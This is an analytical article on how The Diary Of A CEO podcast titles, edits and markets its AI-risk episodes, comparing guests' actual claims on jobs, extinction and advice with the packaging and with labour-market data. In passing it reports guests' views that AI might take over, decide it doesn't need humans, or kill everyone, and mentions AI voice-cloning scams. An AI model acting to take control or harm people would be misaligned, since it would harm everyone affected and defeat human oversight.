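The AI episodes' titles often address the viewer as "you" or include them in a "we", and several give a deadline. Harris's begins "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes". Gawdat's in 2026 was "Tech Whistleblower: You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!", with no explanation of "this". Anyone who had watched Yampolskiy might take it to mean death. But according to The Diary Of A CEO's episode notes, Gawdat mainly talked about lost jobs, civil unrest and the people in charge of AI. One chapter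 is titled "Imagining a Future Where Humanity Is Fine", another "AI Isn't Evil But We Need a Plan", and the last two are about happiness and his legacy.

According to the same notes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI will "likely end humanity". Hinton had mentioned a similar remark to Bartlett a year earlier, but added that his version was "not exactly what he said".

The descriptions are mostly lists of claims, and their verbs vary in certainty more than a quick reader will notice. For Harris's episode, the producers of The Diary Of A CEO wrote that AI "could trigger a global collapse by 2027 if left unchecked" and, in the next line, that it "will take 99% of jobs". They also offered "the real reason governments are afraid to regulate OpenAI and Google", presenting his account as a revelation.

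### The first two minutes

Hinton's episode opens with a joke. Bartlett asks Hinton what he would tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence, and Hinton says, "Train to be a plumber." Bartlett asks if he means it, Hinton says yes, and Bartlett says he will become a plumber.

The editors built this exchange from three separate parts of the interview. Bartlett's question comes from the middle, where Hinton replied that machines would need a long time to match people at physical work, so plumbing was a good bet in the meantime. Bartlett's line about becoming a plumber comes a few minutes later. "Train to be a plumber" is from the very end, when Bartlett asked what Hinton would tell his children if they didn't already have enough money. The edited version keeps the joke but leaves out Hinton's explanation about physical work.

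Another cut changes the meaning more, because anyone who stopped after the montage would think Hinton had resigned from Google in protest. In the montage, Bartlett asks why he left, and Hinton says it was to talk freely at a conference about "how dangerous AI could be". In the full interview, he gives a different main reason: "I was 75 and I wanted to retire." He was making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him, and the conference determined only the exact date. The montage has some basis, since he does say that people who work for a big company hold back from damaging it. But he also says that Google encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and that it "behaved very responsibly". When Bartlett asks what he had wanted to talk about, he answers "AI safety". The phrase "how dangerous AI could be" seems to come from the start of the interview, where he describes his present mission.

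The montage builds to Hinton's warning that unless we do something soon "we're near the end". He said this in the last minutes of the interview, shortly after calling himself agnostic about how things would turn out.

Bartlett added a disclaimer to the start of Gawdat's first AI interview in 2023, which he said he doesn't normally do. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he called the episode "probably the most important podcast episode I have ever recorded" and warned that some of it might leave listeners uncomfortable, upset or sad. He said he was publishing it because he sincerely believed that people had to start a conversation to avoid the future they might be heading for, and that such conversations are often uncomfortable at first.

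He then asked viewers to subscribe as a small favour. Two months earlier, 74% of the channel's viewers hadn't subscribed; the figure was now 69%, and he wanted to get it down to 50%. By the time of Hinton's interview, he said 53% of regular listeners hadn't subscribed. The team also tests the wording of this request. In the notes to The Colin & Samir Show's *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's #1 Show*, Bartlett credits a ten-second change with tripling subscribers.

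Bartlett's disclaimer that something important and upsetting was about to follow was considerate to anyone feeling fragile. It was also good advertising, since few people switch off after hearing such a warning. Bartlett may well have been sincere, but the request to subscribe came so soon afterwards that the seriousness of the subject helped promote the channel.

### Choosing the version that wins

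This wording comes mostly from testing rather than one person's taste. In Coconote's *Lecture on Podcast Marketing with Grace Andrews*, an automatic transcript, the show's former marketing director says the team tests between 20 and 100 thumbnails for an episode. Grace Miller, Head of Failure and Experimentation at Bartlett's media company, FlightStory, gives a similar account in The CEO Magazine's *Seven counter-intuitive lessons from Grace Miller, Head of Failure*. Her team has tried more than 100 creative variations before an episode went live, and over 200 titles for Bartlett's book. It once tested whether a social media image should carry an exclamation mark, and it tested trailer hooks, the opening lines meant to catch a viewer, for almost a year before one made a difference. She says about 70% of experiments are inconclusive, 20% fail and 10% clearly succeed.

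In a split test, a team shows different versions of something to similar groups of people at the same time and keeps the version that does best. When YouTube (2024) introduced its own tool, creators could enter up to three thumbnails, each shown to an equal share of viewers. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the tool keeps the version with the highest watch time, rather than the most clicks. YouTube warns in *Test & compare thumbnails* that many outside tools look only at clicks and may pick a different winner.

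Suppose YouTube shows two thumbnails 10,000 times each. The frightening one gets 600 clicks from people who watch for an average of 10 minutes, or 6,000 minutes in total. The plainer one gets 450 clicks from people who watch for an average of 16 minutes, or 7,200 minutes in total. YouTube's tool would keep the plainer one because it compares watch time rather than clicks. This gives some protection against titles that disappoint viewers, but none against a misleading title on an interview they enjoy anyway.

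Bartlett talks mostly about clicks. On the podcast Hot Smart Rich on 7 January, he praised tiny gains, according to Net Influencer's *'Diary Of A CEO' Host Steven Bartlett Discusses 2026 Business Playbook* (2026). Business Insider's *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains* reports from the same conversation that adding an exclamation mark to a title raised the click-through rate by 0.2%, and changing thumbnails from green to red raised it by 1.4%.

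He probably meant percentage points rather than a relative percentage. If 5% of viewers normally click, a relative rise of 0.2% takes the rate to 5.01%. By a common rule of thumb, a team would have to show each version about 76 million times to detect that difference reliably, but only about 190,000 times to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points. If he did mean points, red thumbnails got 6.4 clicks for every 5 on green ones, a large gain from a change of colour.

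The team can also use the guest's own words. B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the "1% Move"* describes how Bartlett told a Sydney audience in 2024 that he presses a trackpad with his thumb when a guest says something striking. His staff run the line as a Facebook advert, and the best-performing lines supply the adverts' titles and thumbnails. He said this had raised the adverts' click-through rate from one or two per cent to 20%. Although the lines come from the guest, the method favours the one that most startles people who haven't heard the rest of the interview.

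Bartlett's team also tests the episodes themselves before release, playing them to thousands of viewers, tracking their eye movements and cutting the dull parts. Bartlett said in The Publish Press that he wanted to know "what was boring before we published". Hinton's published interview still has plenty of qualifications and technical detail, which are obvious candidates for cutting, and a long discussion of whether a chatbot can have subjective experiences, so if the editors used this system on it, they were lenient.

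All these figures come from Bartlett and his staff, who benefit from sounding scientific about growth. Nobody outside the company has published the tests, and it isn't known which versions of the AI titles lost in testing.

*From credibility to clickbait* (Lee, 2026) quotes Matt Lakajev, founder of a business called Seven Figure Creators, as warning that if you split-test anything forever, "it'll either be World War III or porn". He offers no research for his claim that the brain looks for danger, then recognition, then novelty, before a person has formed a thought in words. His example from the show is easier to assess. He says that an episode with the geopolitical analyst Jiang Xueqin was marketed on a third world war, and that Jiang doesn't say one has begun.

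The AI episodes only partly fit Lakajev's account. The first, in 2023, already had "EMERGENCY EPISODE" in its title, which left little room for the alarm to grow. But the pressure he describes is real, and Hinton told Bartlett that YouTube and Facebook show people "whatever will make them click", which turns out to be more and more extreme material, because that sells advertisements. Bartlett agreed and said it was driving people away from nuance, but neither mentioned the titles of The Diary of a CEO.

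### What Hinton and Gawdat said about control

The full title of Hinton's episode is "Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" (The Singju Post, 2025). The producers wrote it in the first person, but Hinton doesn't say this anywhere in the interview.

He says something close to the opposite several times. He thinks safety research may fail but may also work, and he closes by saying that people could still find a way to build AI that doesn't want to take over. The title expresses certainty, but he says anybody who claims to know exactly what will happen is "talking nonsense".

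Hinton comes closest to saying that we have lost control when he discusses the race between companies and countries, which he doesn't believe anyone will slow down. A sympathetic reader could take the words to mean that race. But most people who see them next to "Godfather of AI" will think of machines, and Hinton thinks the machines are still like a tiger cub, not yet grown.

The first half of the title is also imprecise. It suggests that nobody would listen to Hinton, but by his own account he was slow to recognize the danger himself.

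The producers' description of the episode presents Hinton's estimate of extinction as a real 20% chance. In the interview, he said he didn't know where between the extremes to put it, then gave a gut figure of 10 to 20%. He also said yes when asked whether machines deciding they don't need us is a real risk. He was confident that the danger exists but unsure how big it is, and the description combines that confidence with his highest number.

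Gawdat's first episode has a similar mismatch. The team had the whole recording when they titled the interview "EMERGENCY EPISODE", although Gawdat had objected to the word a minute or two in. When Bartlett asked him whether this was an emergency, he replied, "I don't like the word," and said, "It is an urgency." He wanted a quick and intelligent response, and thought that panic, as in the Covid pandemic, was probably the worst thing people could do.

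Gawdat said that people worry about Skynet, the AI that makes war on humanity in the Terminator films, and "that's not what I fear at all". He thought such a war could happen, but that other dangers were much bigger and only three or four years away. He also described a utopia in which intelligent machines help us to stop damaging the planet, and called it "possibly a likely scenario".

Still, the rest of that title is fair, since Gawdat did speak about the dangers of AI and the title doesn't mention extinction. He called the subject bigger than climate change and said that a point of no return was getting closer, so the producers didn't invent the alarm. They exaggerated it more with Hinton, by presenting as settled something he considers undecided.

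### Whistleblowers, insiders and creators

A guest's billing signals to viewers how much to trust the warning. Some billings are fair. Hinton accepts the nickname "Godfather of AI" and explains it modestly. He says few people believed in neural networks, and because he pushed them for fifty years, the best students who did believe in them came to him. "The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI" only slightly overstates Russell's role, since he and Peter Norvig co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

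"Tech Whistleblower" suits Gawdat much less well. A whistleblower reveals wrongdoing that an organisation wants to hide, often at some personal sacrifice. Gawdat left Google to campaign for happiness. In 2023 he described his former colleagues as geniuses who always wanted to make the world better, and called Google's chief executive a wonderful human being. His best story from Google X is about robotic arms that kept failing to pick up toys. He saw one arm lift a yellow ball as he walked to his office one Friday, and by Monday all the arms could do it. He can describe what it was like to see the technology improve, but he has no misconduct to expose. The word fits Kokotajlo better, because he gave up money to be free to criticise OpenAI.

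Harris appears as an "Ex-Google Insider and AI Expert". He left Google years before ChatGPT came out, and his real expertise is in social media. The description mentions his job there, design ethicist, only in its second paragraph.

The title of Bengio's episode calls him "Creator of AI". He is one of the most important researchers in the field's history, but AI doesn't have a creator, and people had ideas about how to build it before he was born in 1964. Hinton told Bartlett that there had been two rival ideas since the 1950s, and that the mathematicians John von Neumann and Alan Turing already believed in the one modelled on the brain.

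The producers credit Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010. He was certainly early, and in 2011 he presented a paper with the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in its title. But it is hard to prove who first combined such ordinary words, and others had already worked on the problem under names such as "friendly AI". The credit matters less than his years of research on the subject, which the producers also mention in the notes.

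### Inside the conversation

The conversations are quieter and odder than their packaging. Hinton's is quite sad. When Bartlett asks how he feels about his life's work, Hinton says the danger "takes the edge off it". He doesn't feel particularly guilty, because forty years ago nobody expected progress to be so fast, but he now feels a duty to talk about the risks. At 77 he isn't worried for himself, but when he thinks of his children, nephews and nieces, he says, "I just don't like to think about what could happen."

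Some of the most moving passages have nothing to do with extinction. Hinton joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to be sure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never end up on the street. Two of his wives died of cancer. He says he wishes he had spent more time with his second wife, and with his children when they were small. Bartlett presents this regret as a lesson for listeners who are wrapped up in their careers, as he might with any successful guest. Later he uses it to explain why people don't take extinction seriously, saying that we assume humanity will always be here, just as we assume our loved ones will.

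The episodes also include jokes. Hinton describes an American education secretary who thought AI was called "A1". Bartlett compares himself to his French bulldog, Pablo, who doesn't know where Bartlett goes in the morning, and concludes that Pablo's task is to make sure Bartlett never wants to wipe him out.

Bartlett often sounds more upset than his guest. He tells Hinton about lunch with a billionaire friend, who said that the head of a leading AI company privately expects a dystopia and doesn't care about the harm. Bartlett then watched the AI executive's interviews and decided that he was lying to the public. He says the experience has "haunted me a little bit" and is part of why he covers AI so often. When they discuss why Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Hinton says he has no inside information but thinks it was over safety. Bartlett finds the departure "haunting"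 and suggests that Sutskever knows something about what will happen next. Hinton replies more drily that OpenAI seems to have cut the share of its computing power it had promised to safety research.

The show ends each interview with a question that the previous guest left in a diary. Hinton's question was about the biggest threat to human happiness. He had spent an hour and a half on topics that included viruses, killer robots and human extinction, but he chose unemployment, because people need to feel useful.

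Adverts interrupt the warnings. Just after Hinton says that superintelligence might be twenty years away or less, Bartlett starts talking about his girlfriend's struggle to build an online shop. The story introduces an advert for Stan Store, a company he has invested in, with a $100,000 competition and the line "Your next move could quite frankly change everything". He then advertises a ketone drink and tells listeners that he also part-owns the company behind it. The second break advertises a red light mask for wrinkles and places in a private community for 10,000 fans. Bartlett then asks Hinton for his message to world leaders.

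The placement of advertisements can be unintentionally grim. In Harris's chapter list, the first advertising break falls between "We Need a Transition Plan or People Will Starve" and "Who Will Pay Us When All Jobs Are Automated?" Intuit, which makes accounting software, is one of the sponsors. Gawdat's 2026 episode has two breaks, totaling a little over four minutes in two hours, which advertise health tests and ketones.

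The adverts make the warnings easier to sit through because they deal with everyday concerns, such as opening a shop or looking after one's skin. They may also make the warnings harder to believe. Advertising is a large part of why the show exists on this scale. Bartlett told the Los Angeles Times that the show might bring in 60 or 70 million dollars this year.

### The case for alarm

Dull titles reach fewer people, and the people who most need to hear about AI don't already follow it. An interview called "Retired professor considers uncertain risks of neural networks" would be accurate, but most of Hinton's audience would probably not have played it. Bartlett says his listeners range in age from 16 to 66 and are about equally men and women. Andrews says the team asks of every clip and episode whether it is "catching the attention of someone who doesn't care", and that they want people to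 finish an episode having gained something.

Several guests also think that alarm is the right response. Yampolskiy believes that a general superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so a terrifying title fits his view. Hinton wants a huge research effort to start now. His own odds are frightening too, since few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. He told Bartlett that he understands the threat intellectually but finds it very hard to come to terms with emotionally, and hasn't yet managed to. If that is true of Hinton, a calm list of probabilities is unlikely to move a stranger.

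"Nobel Prize Winner: There's A 10 To 20% Chance AI Wipes Us Out" would have been alarming, short and true to the interview. A team that tests dozens of versions could test only titles that the guest would agree with, though it might lose some clicks. The title it used may also have weakened Hinton's appeal by suggesting that control was already lost. He was asking people to press their governments while there was still time, and people who think it is too late have little reason to do that.

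## How did the warnings become career advice?

Hinton had been talking about viruses, robot weapons and the end of humanity when Bartlett asked what career advice he would give people in a world of superintelligence. Hinton replied that machines would need a long time to match people at physical work, so in the meantime "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Bartlett added that this would hold only "until the humanoid robots show up".

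Seven weeks later, Bartlett told Gawdat about the advice but left out that limit. He said he had thought Hinton was joking, but when he asked again, Hinton "looked me dead in the eye" and told him to train as a plumber. Gawdat agreed "100%", then restored the limit by adding "for a while".

During Hinton's interview, Bartlett played a clip of Elon Musk giving gentler advice, to follow your heart and do work you find fulfilling. The Singju Post's transcript wrongly attributes most of those words to Hinton. Musk also said that he needs a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated.

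### Why a plumber?

Hinton told Bartlett that the Industrial Revolution made strong muscles nearly worthless, and that nobody can now make a living digging ditches by hand. He expects AI to do the same to "mundane intellectual labor". New technology has usually created new jobs, and he accepts that cash machines left many bank tellers with more interesting work. But he thinks a machine that can do all routine thinking could do the new routine jobs too.

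Hinton's example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans it into a chatbot and checks the draft, which takes five minutes, so one person can do the work of five people. Bartlett mentioned the popular saying that AI won't take your job, but a person using AI will. Hinton agreed, and said that in many jobs this still means employers need far fewer people.

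He made an exception for healthcare. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, everybody could have five times as much healthcare for the same price, and people would want it. Economists call demand like this elastic. If workers become five times as productive, the price of their work falls to a fifth, and demand rises by about ε% for every 1% fall in price, then the number of workers needed changes by a factor of 5^(ε−1). When ε is 1, employment stays the same. When it is 0, four in five jobs disappear. The complaint letters are roughly this case, since nobody would complain five times as often just because replies were cheaper. When ε is 1.5, employment more than doubles.

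Demand for healthcare may be less elastic than Hinton thinks. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned American families in the 1970s to insurance plans that covered different shares of their medical bills, researchers estimated ε at about 0.2. At that value, a fivefold gain in efficiency would leave just over a quarter of the jobs. But the researchers measured how patients respond to their own bills. Where people wait months for an appointment, more efficient doctors would still have plenty to do.

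Hinton has given career advice about medicine before. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because within five years software would read scans better than they did. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since then. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly. His mistake is a reason to distrust his timing on office jobs, but it also supports his point that people keep wanting more healthcare.

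The case for plumbing rests on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A plumber needs both to work in a different house every day, reach behind cupboards that don't match the plans and feel whether a joint is tight.

Physical jobs aren't automatically safe. Gawdat told Bartlett that driverless cars are already replacing drivers in California, and he blames the slow progress of other robots partly on engineers' insistence on giving them a human form. Hinton himself said only that plumbers are "less at risk". He said he would be "terrified" if he worked in a call centre, and he thought paralegals wouldn't be needed for very long.

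### Five jobs that nobody listed

In August 2025, Bartlett's producers ended the title of Gawdat's episode with "Only These 5 Jobs Will Remain!" A month later they titled Yampolskiy's "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030". Gawdat looks forward to machines taking charge and Yampolskiy thinks they would kill everyone, so the number five probably came from the producers.

Gawdat doesn't list five jobs in the conversation. He comes closest when he says, in The Singju Post's transcript, that we should all be musicians, authors, artists, entertainers and comedians, and that "these are roles that will remain". But in the next sentence he adds a sixth job, plumber, "for the next five to ten years". Shortly before, he had also doubted that he would be able to write a book smarter than AI for many more years, which suggests that authors may not remain.

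At other points he gives different answers about who will keep their jobs. He says the best people in any job will stay "for a while", such as a developer who really understands software architecture. Among architects who design houses, he says, the few who still have work will be those who can tell a client that a pretty house wouldn't suit them. He also says the people who connect best with others will have jobs, ahead of the cleverest.

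In the notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025), the producers wrote that Gawdat explains "how all jobs will be gone by 2037". This contradicts the episode's title, since it leaves none of the five jobs mentioned there. Gawdat doesn't give this date for jobs in the interview. He predicts a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years, and someone may have arrived at 2037 by adding 12 to 2025.

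Yampolskiy described the kind of job he expected to remain but didn't recommend an occupation. *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as saying that the only work left will be jobs where "you prefer another human would do it for you". He also mocked the idea of retraining. Two years earlier, he said, people told artists to learn to code. Then AI learned to code, and the advice was to become a prompt engineer, someone who writes instructions for AI. Then AI got better at that too. He said that if all jobs are going, "there is no plan B", which meant that retraining wouldn't help listeners who had chosen the episode to find out which five jobs to train for.

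The title of Bengio's December 2025 episode included the claim that certain jobs wouldn't exist in 24 months. The producers wrote it, and they had already attributed to Hinton a first-person sentence he never said, so the title is poor evidence of what Bengio believes. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark, reported by Spoken Goods, that current systems can't plan effectively more than an hour ahead.

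Whole occupations very rarely vanish, let alone in two years. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census had disappeared by 2010. He found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Many others had shrunk or changed, so a title about shrinking jobs would have been easier to defend.

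### The forecasts and their dates

Yampolskiy's 99% figure depends on several steps. He said AGI might arrive by 2027. Employers could then buy a worker for the price of a subscription, so jobs done on a computer would disappear first. He said robots were about five years away, after which "all the physical labor can also be automated".

Yampolskiy forecasts that machines will be able to replace nearly everyone by about 2030, not that 99% of people will be out of work by then. He told Bartlett that people often don't use a technology for years after it exists. Engineers had built video phones by the 1970s, but hardly anybody had one until the iPhone, and in the same way we might keep our jobs for much longer.

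Journalists dropped the distinction. Burleigh wrote that joblessness "could reach as high as 99%" within five years and left out the video phones. Northeast Herald, an Indian news site, reported in its headline that 99% of jobs could disappear by 2027, combining his date for AGI with his figure for job losses after the robots arrive.

Burleigh's article appeared in Fortune's Success section under a headline that said people would at least have 80 free hours a week. Yampolskiy had mentioned the free hours as a problem, asking who would pay people and what they would do for meaning.

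In May 2026, Bartlett's team re-released part of the interview as The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), a 37-minute cut subtitled "Will It Really Take All Jobs?" If the label is accurate, listeners replayed the part about work more than the guest's prediction of human extinction.

Gawdat's June 2026 interview came with a forecast that 30% of jobs would be gone by 2027. In his 2025 interview, the figure had appeared only in a thought experiment, when he asked Bartlett to imagine capitalist America with 30% unemployment. Bartlett said there would be unrest in the streets.

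| Date | Guest | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Hinton | Huge job losses "more probable than not" | No date |
| 4 August 2025 | Gawdat | Robots able to do manual work in four to five years, and longer to build enough of them | About 2030 |
| 4 August 2025 | Gawdat (producers' description) | All jobs gone | 2037 |
| 4 September 2025 | Yampolskiy | Machines able to do 99% of work | About 2030 |
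| 27 November 2025 | Harris (producers' description) | 99% of jobs gone | 2030 |
| 18 December 2025 | Bengio (producers' title) | Certain jobs gone within 24 months | December 2027 |
| 1 June 2026 | Gawdat | 30% of jobs gone | 2027 |

None of these forecasts is due yet. Gawdat's latest is due first, and "by 2027" could mean within three months or by the end of next year. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 30% of them is nearly 50 million. Unless people found new work as quickly as they lost it, American unemployment would be higher than in 1933, when about a quarter of workers had no job.

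Burleigh compares Yampolskiy with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could take half of white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Amodei's original warning, to the news site Axios in May 2025, was about *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Even in Burleigh's broader version, Amodei's unemployment figure is about a fifth of Yampolskiy's, although Amodei is the one selling AI.

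### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment was 4.3% in August 2025, just before Yampolskiy's episode came out. To reach the 99% he forecast within five years, it would have to nearly double every year at a constant rate of growth, passing 8% after one year and 15% after two. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University re-examined the American labour market in August 2026 in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". A rise to 8% would have been hard to miss. A slow first year doesn't refute Yampolskiy, who expects AGI to come before the mass unemployment, but it leaves less time for his forecast to come true.

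The Stanford researchers did find that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. The gap had been 13% a year earlier, when the same three published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). That paper used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers, and adjusted for events that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Older workers in the same jobs had not fallen behind.

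The 19% gap compares groups of workers, so it doesn't mean that AI has put 19% of young programmers out of work. An employer who stops hiring beginners will widen the gap without dismissing anybody. AI may not explain all of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers inside the same firm partly accounts for these factors, but a firm that hired too many people may cut its youngest programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

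Still, the pattern fits some of what the guests said. Hinton told Bartlett that job losses were already starting, and mentioned an article in The Atlantic about university graduates struggling to find work. Gawdat's prediction that the best in each job will stay for a while also fits firms that keep experienced staff and hire fewer juniors. But the prediction is poor career advice, because nobody starts out as the best software developer.

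The share of US businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, fewer than half of American firms would be using AI by September 2030, when Yampolskiy's five-year forecast ends. Adoption could speed up, since new technologies often spread slowly and then quickly. The survey also counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of how many workers are affected. But using AI for tasks such as drafting emails is far from replacing staff.

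The guests and Bartlett relied more on stories about single companies. Bartlett told Hinton about a chief executive who had cut his staff from just over 7,000 to 3,600 and expected to reach 3,000 by the end of the summer, because AI agents handled 80% of customer enquiries. Bartlett did not name the executive, so listeners cannot check how much of the cut was due to AI.

When Fortune reported Gawdat's forecast, it named Duolingo, Workday and Klarna as companies that had laid people off or stopped hiring to prepare for AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an awkward example because its chief executive had said three months earlier that cutting customer service had gone too far and lowered quality, and that it was hiring people again.

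Gawdat's example is his own matchmaking start-up, Emma Love. He says he runs it with a tiny team and a lot of AI, and that it would once have needed 350 developers. Very few matchmaking start-ups could ever have paid that many. If the company would not otherwise have existed, AI created a small business without taking anyone's job.

Manual trades offer less evidence. Companies have mostly used humanoid robots in factories and warehouses for a few repetitive tasks, such as moving boxes or loading parts. Nobody yet sells a robot that can find and fix a leak in an ordinary house. So far Hinton has been right about plumbers, but he made his forecast only sixteen months ago, and Gawdat doesn't expect capable robots until around 2030.

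Hinton told Bartlett at the end of their interview that plumbers are also "pretty well paid". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put plumbers' median pay at about $63,000 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers.

### When would it help to be a plumber?

Hinton can warn of extinction and give career advice without contradicting himself. He puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, which leaves at least an 80% chance that his listeners will still need an income. Training as a plumber rather than a lawyer makes no difference if superintelligence kills everyone, so it would be odd for someone as sure of disaster as Yampolskiy to recommend a trade, and he doesn't.

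If AI takes over office work and capable robots follow a few years later, becoming a plumber helps only briefly. An American plumber's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. An 18-year-old who heard Hinton in June 2025 and started that autumn would qualify in 2029 or 2030, just as Gawdat expects robots to become capable of manual work and Yampolskiy expects them to be able to replace nearly everyone. Gawdat thinks manufacturing enough robots will take much longer, but he gives plumbers ten years at most, which would leave the new plumber perhaps five good years. Even then, apprentices may do better than students who borrow for degrees leading to office jobs that no longer exist, because apprentices are paid while they learn.

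Hinton's advice to become a plumber is most useful if AI does most office work and robots stay clumsy for decades. He seems to have this future in mind when he says "in the meantime". But the advice would work best for the first people to follow it. The United States has about half a million plumbers and pipefitters, and around 18 million people in office and administrative jobs. If only 1% of those office workers became plumbers, the trade would gain 180,000 people and grow by more than a third. Wages would probably fall unless people needed much more plumbing.

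Plumbers would also have poorer customers. Gawdat made this point about another job when he challenged Bartlett to name a new one that a machine couldn't do. Bartlett suggested his girlfriend's breathwork retreats, because people would want more human connection. Gawdat asked who paid for them, and Bartlett said it was probably accountants. Gawdat replied that those customers pay with what they earn from their jobs, and later added that demand might disappear because so many people had lost theirs. People need burst pipes fixed more than they need a retreat, but an unemployed accountant would still put off a new bathroom.

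In a slower future, where AI makes most workers more productive and employers adapt over decades, plumbing is a good job for the same reasons as before. So are many of the jobs that Hinton fears for. Bartlett tried to describe this possibility with an example about steam engines and coal, but he couldn't remember the name of the effect, the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In the formula above, this happens when ε is greater than 1. Bartlett suggested that if software became cheap, everything would be software. Gawdat replied "Name me one", which is a weak answer because nobody in 1990 could have named most of the jobs that the internet later created.

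Hinton's advice suits a school leaver, while Gawdat's two suggestions about work, to learn AI tools and to get better at dealing with people, suit somebody who already has a job. Gawdat divides the future into an "era of augmented intelligence", when people work with AI, and an "era of machine mastery", when AI does the work alone. Learning the tools helps in the first era, but Yampolskiy's story about prompt engineers suggests that it may not help for long.

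Gawdat also saw more clearly than the other guests that personal advice wouldn't be enough. Some friends had told him that Americans were resilient and would become entrepreneurs. "You expect a single mother who has three jobs to become an entrepreneur," he told Bartlett, and he said much the same about a truck driver replaced by a driverless truck. He wanted labour ministries to plan for such workers. Bartlett, who has built his show on the idea that listeners can improve their own lives, asked whether he should shut down his office and move into blue-collar work, and Gawdat replied, "I think you're not the problem."

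### Is the job apocalypse marketing?

In May 2026, Scott Galloway, the business professor who had interviewed Harris on his own podcast, came on The Diary of a CEO and described the job apocalypse as marketing. That is a reasonable suspicion about anyone who sells AI. A company that says its product will do half of all office work is also telling investors how big its market could be and customers that their rivals may buy it first. Employers also have a motive to blame AI for redundancies, because it sounds better than blaming falling sales.

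Gawdat recommends the same test. "You follow the money, not what the person is saying," he told Bartlett. His own interview has some problems by that test. The episode, which predicted the end of nearly all jobs, had sponsors including LinkedIn, which sells advertising to employers, and Replit, a tool that lets people build software by describing what they want. Bartlett had told Hinton that using Replit was "amazing and terrifying". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had been a guest in Bartlett's debate on AI agents three months earlier.

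Financial incentives don't always encourage fear, however. Bartlett read Gawdat long passages from *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), a reassuring essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has at least as much to sell as Amodei. Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he says that people will find new things to do and want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and that we will all "get better stuff".

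Galloway's charge is weaker against Hinton, who is retired and gains little from frightening call-centre workers, and against Yampolskiy, who wants a ban on the most powerful systems. It is stronger against the episode titles, because the producers, not the guests, turned a category of jobs into a list of five and gave 2037 as the end of all work. The Stanford findings support Galloway on the scale of the damage so far, but his charge doesn't apply to their payroll data, which show that the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers grew by nearly half in a year.

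## What were listeners told to do outside work?

Bartlett asked Hinton, Gawdat, Yampolskiy and Harris what an ordinary person should do about AI. Besides career advice, their answers covered savings, children, the meaning of life and protest. Some of the advice was about living with a future that listeners can't change, while the rest assumed that they can change it.

### Three banks and a hard drive

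Hinton told Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO that cyber-attacks are one of the few dangers that have "radically" changed what he does. He said they had increased twelvefold in a year. He considers Canadian banks very safe, since none came close to failing in 2008, but thinks an attack might bring one down. His savings are in shares that banks hold for him. If a bank collapsed, the shares would still be his, unless the attacker had already sold them. So he divides his own and his children's money among three banks. If one falls to an attack, he expects the others to become very careful very quickly.

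If each bank has a 1% chance of a ruinous attack, dividing the money among three banks doesn't reduce Hinton's average loss, and it raises his chance of losing something to almost 3%. But if the attacks are independent, his chance of losing everything falls from 1% to one in a million. The plan protects him less if all three banks use the same faulty software, because one attack could hit them all. Hinton also said that by 2030 AI might invent attacks that no person has thought of, and bankers can't easily guard against those.

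Hinton also copies his laptop onto a hard drive in case the internet goes down. This is cheap and sensible, and would help just as much if someone stole the laptop. Both precautions protect him against people who misuse AI, not against extinction.

Harris said on The Diary Of A CEO that a friend's mother had called him after getting a tearful call, apparently from her daughter, saying that a kidnapper wanted money. He guessed that it was an AI scam, but had to track his friend down to be sure. He said that less than three seconds of speech is now enough to copy a voice. Families can protect themselves by agreeing on a password, or by hanging up and calling back on the usual number.

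Yampolskiy's financial advice was riskier. In Sozai's automatic transcript, *The AI Safety Expert*, Bartlett asked whether he should change anything in his life after their conversation. Yampolskiy said he assumed Bartlett already invested heavily in Bitcoin, and Bartlett said he did. Yampolskiy thinks Bitcoin is the only truly scarce resource, because a higher gold price leads people to produce more gold, while nobody can make more Bitcoin than its rules allow. But a scarce thing is valuable only if people want it. Most dead artists' paintings sell for very little, even though nobody can make more of them.

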